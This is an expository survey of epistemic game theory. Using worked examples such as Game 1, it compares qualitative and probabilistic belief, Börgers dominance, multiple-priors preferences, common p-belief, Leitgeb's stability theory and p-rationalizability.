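No independent belief justifies M2. Let a be the probability of U and b the probability of L. The expected payoff is 8ab for M1 and 8(1 − a)(1 − b) for M3. The expected payoff of M2 is always halfway between these two, so M2 can be a best reply only if they are equal, which requires b = 1 − a. In that case M2 gives 8a(1 − a), which is at most 2, while M4 gives 3.

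So M2 is not a best reply to any independent belief, although no strategy strictly dominates it. Pearce's lemma still holds with three players if we allow correlated beliefs, because the separating hyperplane gives one weight for each combination of the others' strategies, and those weights need not be products of separate probabilities. If the payoffs of Players 1 and 2 don't rule out any of their strategies, M2 is rationalizable when correlated beliefs are allowed, but not in the original sense of Bernheim and Pearce, who required beliefs to be independent.

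In this example M2 only ties with M1 and M3, but correlation can make a larger difference in other games. In *Homework 1*, Dean replaces the two 4s in M2 with a variable x, and raises the payoffs of 8 to 10 and the 3 to 4. M2 is then a best reply to some correlated belief if x is at least 5, but to an independent belief only if x is at least about 7.5. *Problem Set 2* (2003) has a game in which one strategy is not a best reply to any independent belief but is the unique best reply to a correlated one, with an expected payoff of 3 when each alternative gives 2.

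Player 3 can believe that her opponents' choices are correlated even when they choose separately and neither influences the other. For example, she might think that they grew up with the same convention, without knowing whether that convention is to play U and L or D and R. Learning that Player 1 had chosen U would then make her more confident that Player 2 had chosen L. Independence rules out this kind of uncertainty, so it is a substantive assumption about what Player 3 believes and doesn't follow from her opponents acting separately.

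Under the weak qualitative rule, requiring beliefs to be independent would not change which profiles are consistent with common belief of rationality. The qualitative counterpart of an independent belief is a possibility set that contains every combination of the choices Player 3 considers possible for each opponent. If the set contains (U, L) and (D, R), it must also contain (U, R) and (D, L). M2 is still rational with all four combinations in the set, because it does better than M1 at (D, R), better than M3 at (U, L), and better than M4 at both.

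Adding combinations to a possibility set never makes a choice irrational under the weak rule, because an alternative would have to do better at the added states as well. When beliefs are probabilistic, the extra combinations take probability away from the ones where M2 does well, so its expected payoff falls below M4's. The model that Bonanno uses to prove property (B) for the weak rule already satisfies independence, since each player in it considers every combination of the others' surviving strategies possible. So every profile that survives deletion remains consistent with common belief of rationality.

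### What Column must know about Row

Players often need to know something about each other's preferences, even when a ranking of outcomes is enough. *Game Theory: Analysis of Strategic Thinking* (Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito, 2025) describes a seller who can ask one or two euros for an object. If the seller knows what the object is worth to the buyer, he can predict which prices the buyer will accept.

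To rule out B in Game 1, Column has to know more than Row's ranking of the outcomes. He must be sure that she prefers a coin toss between her best and worst outcomes to the safe middle one, which depends on her attitude to risk. Bonanno objects that common belief in cardinal payoffs takes this kind of knowledge for granted. If Row were cautious enough to prefer the safe outcome, B would be her best reply to q = 1/2, and the first deletion would not happen.

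## How much of the difference comes from payoffs and decision rules

In Game 1, six profiles are consistent with common belief in the weak qualitative rule, but only (T, L) is consistent with common belief in expected-payoff maximization. The second analysis adds probabilities, but it also replaces a ranking of outcomes with cardinal payoffs and requires a choice to be best on average, whereas the weak rule forbids only choices that the player is sure are worse than another. Changing these one at a time shows that in finite games, adding probabilities makes no difference by itself.

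### Probabilities when players know only the ranking

Suppose the numbers in Game 1 are amounts of money. Row has probabilities and maximizes expected utility, but the only common belief about her tastes is that she prefers more money to less. Her utility might be the square root of the amount, so that 3 is worth about 1.73 to her, 1 is worth 1, and 0 is worth 0. If she thinks L and R are equally likely, T and M each have an expected utility of about 0.87, and B has 1. B is then her best choice, as it is whenever she gives L a probability between about 0.42 and 0.58.

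More generally, let the worst outcome have utility 0, the middle one 1 and the best one x, and let q be the probability of L. B does at least as well as T if xq ≤ 1, and at least as well as M if x(1 − q) ≤ 1. Some q satisfies both exactly when x is at most 2. We know from the ranking only that x is greater than 1, so the ranking can't settle whether B is ever optimal. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) gives two examples, one on each side of this threshold. In both, each of two risky strategies pays 1 in one column and 0 in the other. A safe strategy that pays 0.4 is never optimal, while one that pays 0.7 is optimal when the two columns are equally likely, though both have the same place in the ranking.

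Once some belief justifies B, no strategy is deleted, and all six profiles are possible again. Column can play R because he expects B, Row can play M because she expects R, and T and L are best replies to each other.

This can matter even if Row isn't cautious. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she will never play B. But Column may play R because Column thinks she is cautious, and Row may play M because she expects Column to play R.

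Trost gives an example with three columns. A safe strategy pays 2 in every column, a second pays 1, 3 and 4, and a third pays 4, 1 and 1. Playing the second with probability 60 percent and the third with probability 40 percent yields at least 2.2 on average in every column, so the safe strategy never maximizes expected money. But suppose that each unit of money up to 2 adds 2 units of utility, and each unit above 2 adds only 0.5. A player who thinks the columns equally likely then gets an expected utility of 4 from the safe strategy, about 3.8 from the second and 3 from the third.

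Trost also finds that one can exclude such compromise strategies without assuming expected-payoff maximization. It is enough that a player never prefers the column-by-column average of two strategies' payoffs to both strategies. He proves this for a related procedure that deletes whole profiles, but Game 1 illustrates the idea. T and M average 1.5 in each column, which is better than B. If Row meets the condition, she likes at least one of T and M as much as that average, so she prefers that strategy to B. A cautious Row violates the condition, because she would rather have 1.5 for sure than gamble on T or M.

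The payoffs in Game 1 can fairly be read as utilities, in which case a Row who values the best outcome at 1.73 is playing a different game. On that reading, the prediction (T, L) relies on information about how Row compares gambles, which the qualitative analysis does not include.

### Börgers dominance

Tilman Börgers (1993) worked out what follows if players maximize expected utility but only their rankings of outcomes are common knowledge. In *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium*, Epstein (1997) explains that the standard model treats players' beliefs as private but their attitudes to risk as common knowledge, and that Börgers's assumption reduces this asymmetry.

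The result is a new kind of dominance. A strategy s is Börgers-dominated if, for every non-empty set E of the other players' strategy combinations, some pure strategy t weakly dominates s on E, meaning against the combinations in E alone. The strategy t may differ from set to set, so there may be no single strategy that dominates s on all of them. In Game 1, T does better than B on {L} and M does better on {R}, but neither weakly dominates B on {L, R}, so B is not Börgers-dominated.

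Börgers proved that a strategy in a finite game is Börgers-dominated exactly when no probabilistic belief and utility function that fits the ranking together make it optimal. The proof of one direction is short. Let E be the set of combinations to which the player gives positive probability. If t weakly dominates s on E, then t has a higher expected utility than s under every utility function that fits the ranking. So if s is optimal, no pure strategy weakly dominates it on E.

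For the other direction, suppose that no pure strategy weakly dominates s on some set E of k combinations. We can make s optimal by giving the player a very cautious utility function:

1. List the outcomes from worst to best, and let the step from the jth outcome to the next add εʲ to her utility, where ε is a small positive number. Each step then adds much less than the one before.
2. Give each combination in E a probability of c/εʲ, where j is the rank of the outcome that s yields there and c makes the probabilities add up to 1.
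3. Wherever an alternative t does worse than s, it loses at least εʲ⁻¹ in utility, which is at least c/ε after weighting by the probability. Wherever t does better, its weighted gain is less than 2c, provided ε is at most 1/2.
4. Unless t does exactly as well as s throughout E, it does worse somewhere. It therefore loses at least c/ε in total and gains less than 2kc, so s is better when ε is below 1/(2k).

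In Game 1, B yields the same outcome in both columns, so this construction gives even odds. Switching from B to T risks losing the large step from 0 to 1 to gain the small step from 1 to 3.

Cheng and Börgers's general theorem helps explain why this kind of dominance is so unlike Pearce's. When beliefs vary but the utility function is fixed, expected utility is linear in the belief. A separating hyperplane then yields, for each strategy that is never optimal, a mixed strategy that dominates it. When the utility function varies too, expected utility involves products of beliefs and utilities, so it is not linear in the pair and the theorem does not apply.

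### What ties change

Börgers dominance can delete more than strict dominance by pure strategies, as these payoffs for Row show:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 1 |
| t | 2 | 1 |
| u | 1 | 2 |

No pure strategy strictly dominates s, because t is better than s only against L and u is better only against R. The weak rule therefore allows s if Row considers both columns possible. But s is Börgers-dominated, because t weakly dominates it on {L} and {L, R}, and u weakly dominates it on {R}. If Row gives L positive probability, t has a higher expected utility than s, and if she gives L zero probability, u does.

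Trost shows that expected-utility maximization with unknown utility functions leads to the repeated deletion of Börgers-dominated strategies, and uses a similar game to show that this differs from deletion by pure strict dominance.

The two procedures coincide in games without ties, where a player's strategies all give her different payoffs against any given combination of the others' choices. If s is Börgers-dominated in such a game, some t weakly dominates it on the set of all combinations. Since there are no ties, t does strictly better than s against every combination. So in these games, probabilities combined with only a ranking of outcomes give exactly the qualitative prediction. All six profiles returned in Game 1 because it has no ties.

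### Probabilities with the weak rule

We can also keep the probabilities and cardinal payoffs and change only the decision rule. Under one such rule, a choice is irrational only if the player assigns probability 1 to some particular alternative being better. At even odds, T is better than B with probability only 1/2, so B is rational.

One model of Game 1 has a state for each of the six profiles, and each player considers all of the other's strategies equally likely. Neither player is ever sure that a particular alternative is better than their own strategy, so there is common belief in rationality at every state, and all six profiles are possible.

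In a finite model this had to happen, because probability-one belief and qualitative belief agree about every event. They can differ in infinite models, but a theorem that Satoshi Fukuda published in 2020 covers both. Fukuda restates it in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (2024). Suppose the players' rationality, in the sense of the weak rule, is common belief, and no player ever believes she is rational when she isn't. Then the players choose strategies that survive iterated deletion of strategies strictly dominated by pure strategies. The converse holds too.

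This theorem places no conditions on how an individual player's beliefs fit together, because the definition of common belief supplies what the proof needs. The definition requires an event F that contains the actual state, and at every state in F everyone must believe whatever follows from F. Suppose that throughout F everyone is rational and plays strategies that survive m rounds. Then everyone believes, throughout F, that the others play such strategies. If strategy t does better than strategy s against all the surviving strategies of the others, everyone also believes that t is better than s, so no rational player chooses s at any state in F.

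An earlier version of the paper, Fukuda (2021), also titled *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, gives conditions under which a player is never wrong in believing that she is rational. To see where each condition enters, imagine a player who is irrational, because she chooses s while believing that t is better:

- She is certain of her own strategy, so she believes that she is choosing s.
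- She is certain of her own beliefs, so she believes that she believes t to be better.
- By finite conjunction, she believes both of these things together.
- By monotonicity, which means that she believes whatever follows from something she believes, she believes that she is irrational.
- By consistency, she does not also believe that she is rational.

A player can be quite wrong about how the other players form their beliefs. Possibility sets satisfy these conditions if they are never empty, they allow positive introspection, and the player is certain of her own choice. In the 2024 version, Fukuda shows that probability-one belief works just as well when each player is certain of her own type and strategy.

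In a game from the same paper, players whose rationality is common belief can still choose an action that iterated elimination of dominated actions removes. For each of two players, a always yields 0, b always yields 1, and c yields 2 unless the other plays a, in which case it yields 0. Since b dominates a, and c dominates b once a is removed, only (c, c) survives. Yet Fukuda constructs a state at which both players are rational, their rationality is common belief, and both choose b. Each believes an event that implies that the other is playing b or c, but doesn't believe what it implies, and so doesn't conclude that c is better. These players also aren't certain of their own strategies and beliefs.

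### Other ways of valuing uncertain outcomes

Epstein says many economists regard simple requirements such as transitivity as more basic to rationality than the full set of expected utility axioms. There is also evidence that people avoid gambles whose odds they don't know. Epstein therefore allows almost any rule for ranking uncertain outcomes, subject to some regularity conditions. He proves that common knowledge of rationality always leads to a procedure that repeatedly deletes the strategies that are not optimal under any of the permitted preferences. For Game 1, we then only have to check whether any of those preferences makes B optimal.

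The smallest departure from expected utility keeps the probabilities but lets a player value gambles in any way that favours higher chances of better outcomes. Epstein shows that this allows exactly the same strategies as Börgers's assumption. A strategy that is optimal under such preferences cannot be weakly dominated on the set of combinations the player thinks have positive probability.

In the multiple-priors model, a player has a set of probability distributions and values each strategy by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Suppose Row's distributions give L a probability anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. With the original payoffs, T and M are each worth 0.75 to her, while B is worth 1. So B can be optimal even if her attitude to risk is fixed and commonly known.

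The amount of uncertainty matters, and in one version Epstein controls it with a single number, ε. The player gives one distribution a weight of 1 − ε and leaves a weight of ε for others. At ε = 0 this is ordinary expected utility. In Game 1, B can be optimal once ε reaches 1/3, because B is optimal only if the range of probabilities for L runs from at most 1/3 to at least 2/3.

Multiple priors don't justify every compromise strategy. Suppose one strategy pays 4 against L and 1 against R, a second pays 10 and 0, and a third pays 3 and 3. No pure strategy strictly dominates the first. But none of the three does better against R than against L, so a player with multiple priors evaluates all of them using her lowest probability for L. The first does at least as well as the second only if that probability is at most 1/7, and at least as well as the third only if it is at least 2/3, so the first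 is never optimal. In Game 1, by contrast, her worst case is R for T and L for M, so she evaluates the two strategies using different probabilities.

Epstein's most permissive example requires only monotone preferences, under which a player prefers one strategy to another if it does better in every case. For any strategy s that no pure strategy strictly dominates, he constructs a monotone preference that makes s optimal. This preference ranks strategies by their worst result relative to s. In Game 1, if s is B, then B scores 0, while T and M both score −1. Common knowledge that players have monotone preferences and act on them therefore gives the same profiles as common belief in the weak qualitative rule.

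All the other preferences Epstein discusses are monotone too, and his procedure always leaves at least one profile. So when deletion by pure strict dominance leaves a single profile, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all these theories predict that profile.

### Mixed strategies without probabilistic beliefs

So far, probabilities have not been enough to exclude B when the payoffs or the decision rule were too weak. B can also be excluded without giving Row any probabilities.

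Hillas and Samet define four kinds of rationality for players who have only possibility sets. Under each, a player is rational if no strategy dominates her choice on the set of combinations she considers possible. The definitions differ in whether the dominance is strict or weak and in whether the dominating strategy must be pure or may be mixed. The definition that uses strict dominance by a pure strategy is the weak rule.

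If we allow domination by mixed strategies, a fair coin toss between T and M strictly dominates B whichever columns Row considers possible. Common knowledge of this kind of rationality therefore leaves only (T, L). The argument uses no probabilities other than the coin's, but we need cardinal payoffs to evaluate the toss.

For strict dominance by mixed strategies, one can turn a qualitative model into a probabilistic one, state by state. If no mixed strategy strictly dominates a player's choice on her possibility set, then by Pearce's lemma her choice is a best reply to some probability distribution over that set. Hillas and Samet call this a roundabout way to get a result they can prove directly.

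Börgers dominance has a qualitative counterpart as well. A strategy avoids it exactly when there is some possibility set on which no pure strategy weakly dominates that strategy. So each of the main assumptions about players with probabilities matches a test that uses only possibility sets:

| Assumption about a player with probabilities | Her choice must pass this test on some possibility set | B in Game 1 | s in the game with ties |
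|---|---|---|---|
| She maximizes expected payoff | No mixed strategy strictly dominates it | excluded | excluded |
| She maximizes expected utility, but others know only her ranking | No pure strategy weakly dominates it | allowed | excluded |
| She is never sure that a particular alternative is better | No pure strategy strictly dominates it | allowed | allowed |

Hillas and Samet also give one theorem that characterizes common knowledge of all four kinds of rationality. But with weak dominance, the procedure has to delete strategy profiles instead of strategies, and it matters whether the players' beliefs are true.

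If Row has no probabilities, a coin toss between T and M may or may not be a reason to call B irrational, depending on how she evaluates the toss, even if she never makes it. Considered column by column, the toss gives her 1.5 on average whatever Column does, which is a good reason to prefer it to B. But she may instead picture herself after the toss, stuck with either T or M and still unsure what Column will do. With the multiple priors described above, T and M are each worth only 0.75 to her, so she would rather have B.

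Epstein uses the second way of thinking, which he credits to Kin Chung Lo, to defend leaving mixed strategies out of his analysis. He also reports Peter Klibanoff's result that if players with multiple priors can use mixed strategies, the usual deletion by mixed dominance applies again.

### An infinite game in which probabilities do matter

The match between probabilities and dominance can fail when players have infinitely many strategies. In an example by the economist Andrew Postlewaite, two players each name a whole number, starting from 0. A player who names 0 gets 1. A player who names a positive number gets 2 if it is higher than the other player's number, and 0 otherwise.

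Under the weak rule, every profile is consistent with common belief of rationality. A player who considers all numbers possible can't be sure that any one number is better than another, since every positive number earns 0 against a larger one. Allowing mixed strategies doesn't change this, because any mixture also does badly against a large enough number.

When beliefs are probabilistic, naming 0 is never optimal. Whatever a player believes, the probability that the other's number is below n approaches 1 as n grows, so some large n has an expected payoff above 1. If nobody names 0, then naming 1 can never win, and a larger number is better. Once 1 is ruled out, naming 2 can never win, and so on. Every number is eventually ruled out, so common belief in expected-payoff maximization is impossible.

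The argument works for any utility function that fits the ranking, so cardinal payoffs are not responsible for this. The argument does depend on countable additivity, the standard requirement that the probabilities of separate events add up even when there are infinitely many. Without it, a player could give every particular number probability 0 while being certain that the other will name some number. Naming any positive number would then have an expected payoff of 0, and naming 0 would be optimal.

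### Can we choose the belief and the rule separately?

Someone might reply that each kind of belief comes with its own decision rule. A possibility set has no weights, so a player can't use it alone to maximize expected payoff. A player who has probabilities but follows only the weak rule ignores most of what she believes.

The second point is mistaken about the role of the weak rule. A theorist who assumes the rule assumes only that players never break it, not that they use it to choose. Players who maximize expected payoff meet that condition.

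A deeper version of the reply is that beliefs may themselves be defined by preferences. In the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage, a person's probabilities are a way of describing her preferences among gambles. Epstein and Trost define even all-or-nothing belief this way, so that a player believes an event if what she would get outside that event never affects her preferences. On this view, choosing a theory of preference also determines what the player believes, so we can't always vary one while holding the other fixed. For example, the move to multiple priors changed Row's decision rule but also replaced her single distribution with a set of distributions.

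It may then be unclear what she believes. Suppose one of Row's distributions gives R probability 0 and another gives it 0.1. By Epstein's definition, she doesn't believe that Column will play L, because her payoff against R can still affect her choice. Other theorists define belief differently for such players. Epstein prefers his definition partly because it lets him attribute the differences in his results to the broader notion of rationality alone.

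## Conjunction: when believing each part is not believing the whole

Few players can be certain that a stranger is rational, but many would say they believe it if they thought it 95 percent likely. We can define belief this way by fixing a threshold p and saying that a player p-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. The threshold should be above 1/2, since otherwise she could believe both an event and its opposite.

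When the threshold for belief is below 1, a player can believe E and believe F without believing "E and F", which violates the conjunction property. Deletion arguments combine beliefs about several opponents and several layers of belief, so they could fail without this property. Whether they do depends on the decision rule and on how we define common belief.

### How errors add up

When a possibility set describes a player's beliefs, believing E and believing F implies believing "E and F". If both events hold at every state the player considers possible, then so does "E and F", and the same is true for any number of events. Assigning probability 1 to E and to F also implies assigning probability 1 to "E and F", because if each event has probability 0 of failing, the probability that at least one fails is also 0.

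When the belief threshold p is below 1, the chances of error accumulate. If a player p-believes each of K events, each fails with probability at most 1 − p, so at least one fails with probability at most K(1 − p). She must therefore give the conjunction a probability of at least 1 − K(1 − p). For two events and a threshold of 0.95, this bound is only 0.90. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) uses the bound to compare different versions of common belief.

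The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the best-known consequence, the lottery paradox, in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, and the threshold for belief is 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so you believe of each one that it will lose. If you also had to believe the conjunction of these beliefs, you would believe that all the tickets will lose, although you are certain that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery recreates the paradox for any threshold below 1.

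The same thing happens with opponents. Suppose a player has ten opponents and thinks each is rational with probability 0.95. If she considers their rationality independent, the probability that all ten are rational is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. It could be as high as 0.95 if she thinks they are either all rational or all irrational, and as low as 0.50 if she is sure that at most one is irrational.

Suppose she can join a project in which she gains 1 if all ten opponents do their part and loses 2 if anyone fails, and that only rational opponents do their part. She should join if the probability that all ten are rational is above 2/3, so she should join if it is 0.95 but not if it is 0.60 or 0.50. All three probabilities are consistent with her 0.95-believing each opponent to be rational, so we can't predict her choice from that fact alone. If she instead has a possibility set and believes each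 opponent to be rational, she also believes that all of them are, and she joins.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has tried to keep both a probability threshold and conjunction. In his stability theory, a person's strongest belief is a set of states, and she believes whatever holds throughout that set, just as with a possibility set. But the set must also be stable, meaning it would remain more likely than not no matter what she learned that was compatible with it.

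In a finite model, a set is stable if each state in it is more probable than all the states outside it put together. The set then remains more probable than not even if a player learns the most damaging thing she could, that the actual state is either one particular state in the set or some state outside it. Stability also makes any event that omits a state in the set less probable than the set. So if the set is her strongest belief, she believes exactly those events that are at least as probable as it, and her beliefs satisfy both a threshold and conjunction.

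The drawback is that the threshold depends on her probabilities and on how finely she divides up the possibilities. In the lottery, if each ticket's winning is a separate state, the only stable set contains all 1,000 states, so she doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose. If she only distinguishes ticket 1 winning from ticket 1 losing, she believes that it will lose. Leitgeb accepts that what we believe depends on context in this way.

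In games, this can make a player's beliefs change abruptly when one opponent is added. Suppose a player thinks that each of her opponents is rational with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and that the states specify which opponents are rational. With thirteen opponents, the state where all are rational has probability 0.513, so it is stable on its own and she can believe that all thirteen are rational. With fourteen, the probability that all are rational falls to 0.488. The smallest stable set then contains every state with at least two rational opponents, so the most she can believe is that at least two are rational.

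Her beliefs also depend on how the opponents' rationality is correlated. If she is sure that at most one of ten opponents is irrational, and gives each a 5 percent chance of being irrational, every stable set includes all of these possibilities. So she doesn't believe that any particular opponent is rational, even though she considers each one 95 percent likely to be.

### Common p-belief

Most game theorists who use thresholds accept the loss of conjunction, so they need a definition of common belief that works without it. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet gave one in 1989. An event F is p-evident if everyone p-believes F at every state in F. An event E is common p-belief at a state if that state belongs to some p-evident event F such that everyone p-believes E at every state in F.

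One might instead require that everyone p-believes E, that everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E, and so on. Monderer and Samet showed that this is equivalent. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) extended the result to players who may receive any of uncountably many signals.

The equivalence holds even though it combines infinitely many layers of belief, because a player is certain of her own beliefs. If she p-believes that everyone p-believes E, then she p-believes E herself, since she can't be mistaken about her own beliefs. So each layer implies the one before it, and the layers form a shrinking sequence of events. The probability that all the events in such a sequence hold is the limit of their separate probabilities, so if each has probability at least p, their conjunction does too.

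A different and weaker notion results from following the beliefs of one player at a time: Ann p-believes E, Ann p-believes that Bob p-believes E, Ann p-believes that Bob p-believes that Ann p-believes E, and so on, with similar chains starting from Bob. Morris calls this iterated p-belief. For p = 1 it is equivalent to common p-belief, but for lower thresholds it isn't, as Morris shows with six equally likely states and a threshold of 0.6:

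| | Groups of states the player can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| Ann | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5, 6} |
| Bob | {1, 3, 4}, {2, 5, 6} |

Let E be the event {1, 2, 3}, and suppose the actual state is 3. Ann is certain of E, and Bob gives it a probability of 2/3. What does Bob believe about Ann?

- Ann 0.6-believes E at states 1, 2 and 3. Bob considers 1, 3 and 4 possible, so he gives this a probability of 2/3.
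- Ann 0.6-believes that Bob 0.6-believes E at states 3 and 4. Bob gives this a probability of 2/3 too.

All the longer chains also hold at state 3. But Ann has both beliefs only at state 3, which Bob gives probability 1/3. So Bob 0.6-believes each of two facts about Ann but not their conjunction, and E is not common 0.6-belief at any state.

The gap can be much larger. For any thresholds p and r with 1/2 < r ≤ p < 1, Morris constructs a model in which an event is almost certain to be iterated p-belief but is never common r-belief. With p = 0.999 and r = 0.501, the construction uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states. If we fix the number of states, the gap closes as p approaches 1.

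This difference can determine what players do. In one of Morris's games, two players can each invest or stay out. Both get 9 if both invest, a player who invests alone loses 10, and staying out gives 0. Investing is worthwhile only if the other player invests with probability at least 10/19. Morris adds a small chance that one player has received a signal that makes staying out dominant. Even when it is almost certain that the normal payoffs are iterated p-belief, with p as close to 1 as we like, staying out after every signal can be the only strategy that survives iterated deletion for each player. Common p-belief determines which strategies survive here. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, also find that which theories of play are robust depends on the notion of almost common certainty used.

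### Deletion with a threshold rule

We can adapt the weak rule of rationality to thresholds by calling a choice of s irrational if the player p-believes that some particular alternative t is better. Suppose it is common p-belief that everyone is rational in this sense. Iterated deletion of strategies strictly dominated by pure strategies still follows, even though p-belief lacks the conjunction property:

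1. By definition, the actual state belongs to a p-evident event F, and throughout F everyone p-believes that all the players are rational.
2. Each player is certain of her own choice and beliefs, so she knows whether she is rational. She couldn't give a positive probability to being rational if she weren't. So everyone is rational throughout F.
3. The rest of the argument is the same as for Fukuda's theorem, with p-belief in place of belief. Each player p-believes F, so she p-believes that the others play strategies that have survived so far, and she never plays one that the next round deletes.

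The third step draws conclusions from a single belief, the belief in F, so it doesn't require combining two beliefs.

The argument requires common p-belief in the joint event that everyone is rational. Suppose instead that Ann's rationality and Bob's rationality are common p-belief only separately. Ann then p-believes that Bob is rational, and she p-believes that Bob p-believes that she is rational. But she may not p-believe the conjunction of the two, and both must be true to ensure that Bob avoids a strategy that the second round deletes. Ann may therefore play a strategy that the third round deletes.

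In Game 1 these deletions remove nothing, and all six profiles are consistent with common p-belief in this kind of rationality for every p above 1/2. To see this, suppose Row always thinks L and R are equally likely, and Column always assigns probability 1/2 to B and 1/4 each to T and M. Then neither player thinks any particular alternative is more than 50 percent likely to be better, so both players are rational in this sense at every state.

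### What the threshold rule gets wrong

Suppose Row can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that gains her 1 against L and loses her 100 against R. She thinks L is 95 percent likely. With a threshold of 0.95, she believes the risk is better, so the rule forbids her to play safe. But her expected payoff from the risk is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05.

The rule depends only on how likely an alternative is to be better, not on how much better it would be. When the threshold p is 1, the rule never forces a player to accept a lower expected payoff, but for any p below 1 it can. Raising the threshold to 0.999 does not prevent this if the possible loss is 10,000.

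Some philosophers let the threshold for belief rise with the stakes. In this example the threshold would have to be above 100/101, the probability of L at which the two choices have equal expected payoffs. To find it, we would have to do the expected-payoff calculation that the threshold was meant to replace. Different players, or the same player considering different alternatives, would also need different thresholds, while common p-belief uses one for everyone.

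A low threshold may even leave a player with no rational choice. Suppose Row thinks these three columns equally likely:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Then x is better than y with probability 2/3, y is better than z with probability 2/3, and z is better than x with probability 2/3. If the threshold is 0.6, then for each strategy she believes that another is better, so every choice is irrational. Yet all three have an expected payoff of 2. This is the voting paradox, with states in place of voters. It can't arise with three strategies if the threshold is above 2/3, because one of them must be the best, or tied for the best, with probability at least 1/3.

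### p-rationalizability

If players maximize expected payoff, common p-belief in rationality leads to a weaker form of rationalizability. Hu (2007), in *On p-rationalizability and approximate common certainty of rationality*, shows that the players choose p-rationalizable strategies, which are the ones that survive repeated elimination. Each round keeps the strategies that are a best reply to some belief that gives probability at least p to the others' remaining strategies. The rest of the probability can go to strategies that earlier rounds removed. Germano and Zuazo-Garin (2015), in *Bounded Rationality and Correlated Equilibria*, describe Hu's result as a full characterization of rationality and common p-belief in it.

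In Game 1, the first round removes B for any p, but Column may still give B a probability of up to 1 − p. He prefers L only when B is less than 50 percent likely, so if p is above 1/2, the second round removes R and the third removes M. (T, L) is therefore the only prediction for every p above 1/2, while the threshold rule allows all six profiles for those same values. If p is 1/2 or below, T, M, L and R all survive.

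Suppose we raise Column's payoff from R against B from 1 to 9. If he assigns probability b to B, his expected payoff is 1 − b from L and 9b from R. He prefers L only if b is below 0.1, so p must be above 0.9 for (T, L) to be the only prediction. At p = 0.8, Column can play R because he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Row will irrationally play B, and Row can play M because she expects R. Four profiles are then possible, whereas only (T, L) would be possible if rationality were common belief with probability 1. Under the threshold rule, raising the payoff makes no difference because Column's ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

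This calculation generalizes. Suppose a pure or mixed strategy does better than s by at least g against every strategy the others have left, but may do worse by up to h against strategies already removed. Then s can't be a best reply if pg > (1 − p)h, that is, if p > h/(g + h). For R in the modified game, g is 1 and h is 9, so the threshold is 0.9.

A finite game has only finitely many deletions, so some p below 1 is high enough for all of them. Above that level, p-rationalizability gives exactly the rationalizable strategies. But no single p below 1 is high enough for every game, since we can always make h larger. Hu shows that the strategies allowed by common p-belief of rationality come close to the rationalizable ones as p approaches 1, even in games with infinitely many strategies, as long as the strategy sets are compact.

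In these examples, players can be irrational only at states where rationality is not common p-belief. Germano and Zuazo-Garin point out that if rationality is common p-belief at every state of a model, for any p above 0, then everyone is rational at every state. This is because a player knows whether she is rational, so at a state where she isn't, she assigns probability 0 to everyone being rational.

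Germano and Zuazo-Garin therefore use a different condition, which requires only that each player always p-believes that her opponents are rational. By also assuming that the players' beliefs come from a common prior, they can estimate p from behaviour. In data on penalty kicks in European professional football, kickers shot left 40 percent of the time and goalkeepers jumped right 58 percent of the time. Given the recorded success rates, goalkeepers would have saved 21 percent of shots by always jumping left and 20 percent by always jumping right, so jumping right that often was a slight mistake. Germano and Zuazo-Garin calculate that at least 96 percent of each side's choices were consistent with common knowledge of payoff maximization.

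### Confidence that fades at higher layers

Common p-belief applies the same threshold at every layer of belief, but a player might be fairly sure that her opponent is rational and much less sure about his beliefs about her beliefs. In *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020) study what happens when confidence varies by layer. Their example adapts Ariel Rubinstein's email game.

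Two players decide whether to attack. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. If both attack, each gets 0.4 in good conditions and −0.4 in bad ones. A player who attacks alone gets 1 less than that, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. Only Player 1 learns the conditions. If they are good, the players' computers send a message and confirmations back and forth until one gets lost. Each has a 1/2 probability of getting lost.

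With common belief in rationality, nobody attacks, however many messages get through. In good conditions, attacking is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 60 percent likely to attack. Player 1 doesn't attack in bad conditions. If Player 2 receives no message, he thinks conditions are bad with probability 2/3, so he doesn't attack either. If Player 1 knows that conditions are good but gets no confirmation, she thinks with probability 2/3 that Player 2 received nothing, so she doesn't attack. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

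This reasoning still holds if each player assigns a probability p above 2/3 to the other being rational, and the same p applies at every higher layer. Each step then gives a probability of at least 2p/3, which is more than 0.4, that the other won't attack. But if p falls towards 0 at higher layers, attacking becomes possible once enough messages have arrived. Rubinstein thought it hard to imagine that players who had exchanged many messages would not attack, and such a decline in confidence is one way to explain that intuition.

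### Infinitely many beliefs

In infinite models, even the two kinds of certainty differ. With a possibility set, a player who believes each event in a collection also believes that they all occur, however large the collection is. Probability-one belief guarantees this only for countably many events, which can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on. For example, if a point is chosen at random from the line between 0 and 1, each point has probability 0, so you are certain of each point that it won't be chosen, even though you know that one will be.

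This can affect what counts as rational even under the original weak rule, which counts a choice as irrational only if the player is certain that a particular alternative is better. Suppose Column picks a point between 0 and 1 and gets the same payoff whatever he picks. Row can decline to play and get 0, or name a point. She wins 1 if her point differs from Column's and loses 1 if it matches.

If Row's possibility set contains every point, she may decline, because for each point she could name, she considers it possible that naming it loses. But no probability distribution makes declining rational. At most countably many points can have positive probability, so there is always some point she is certain Column didn't pick, and she is certain that naming it is better than declining.

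If Column could pick only whole numbers, the two kinds of belief would agree again. Row could give every number a positive probability, and then she would not be certain that any given number was safe to name.

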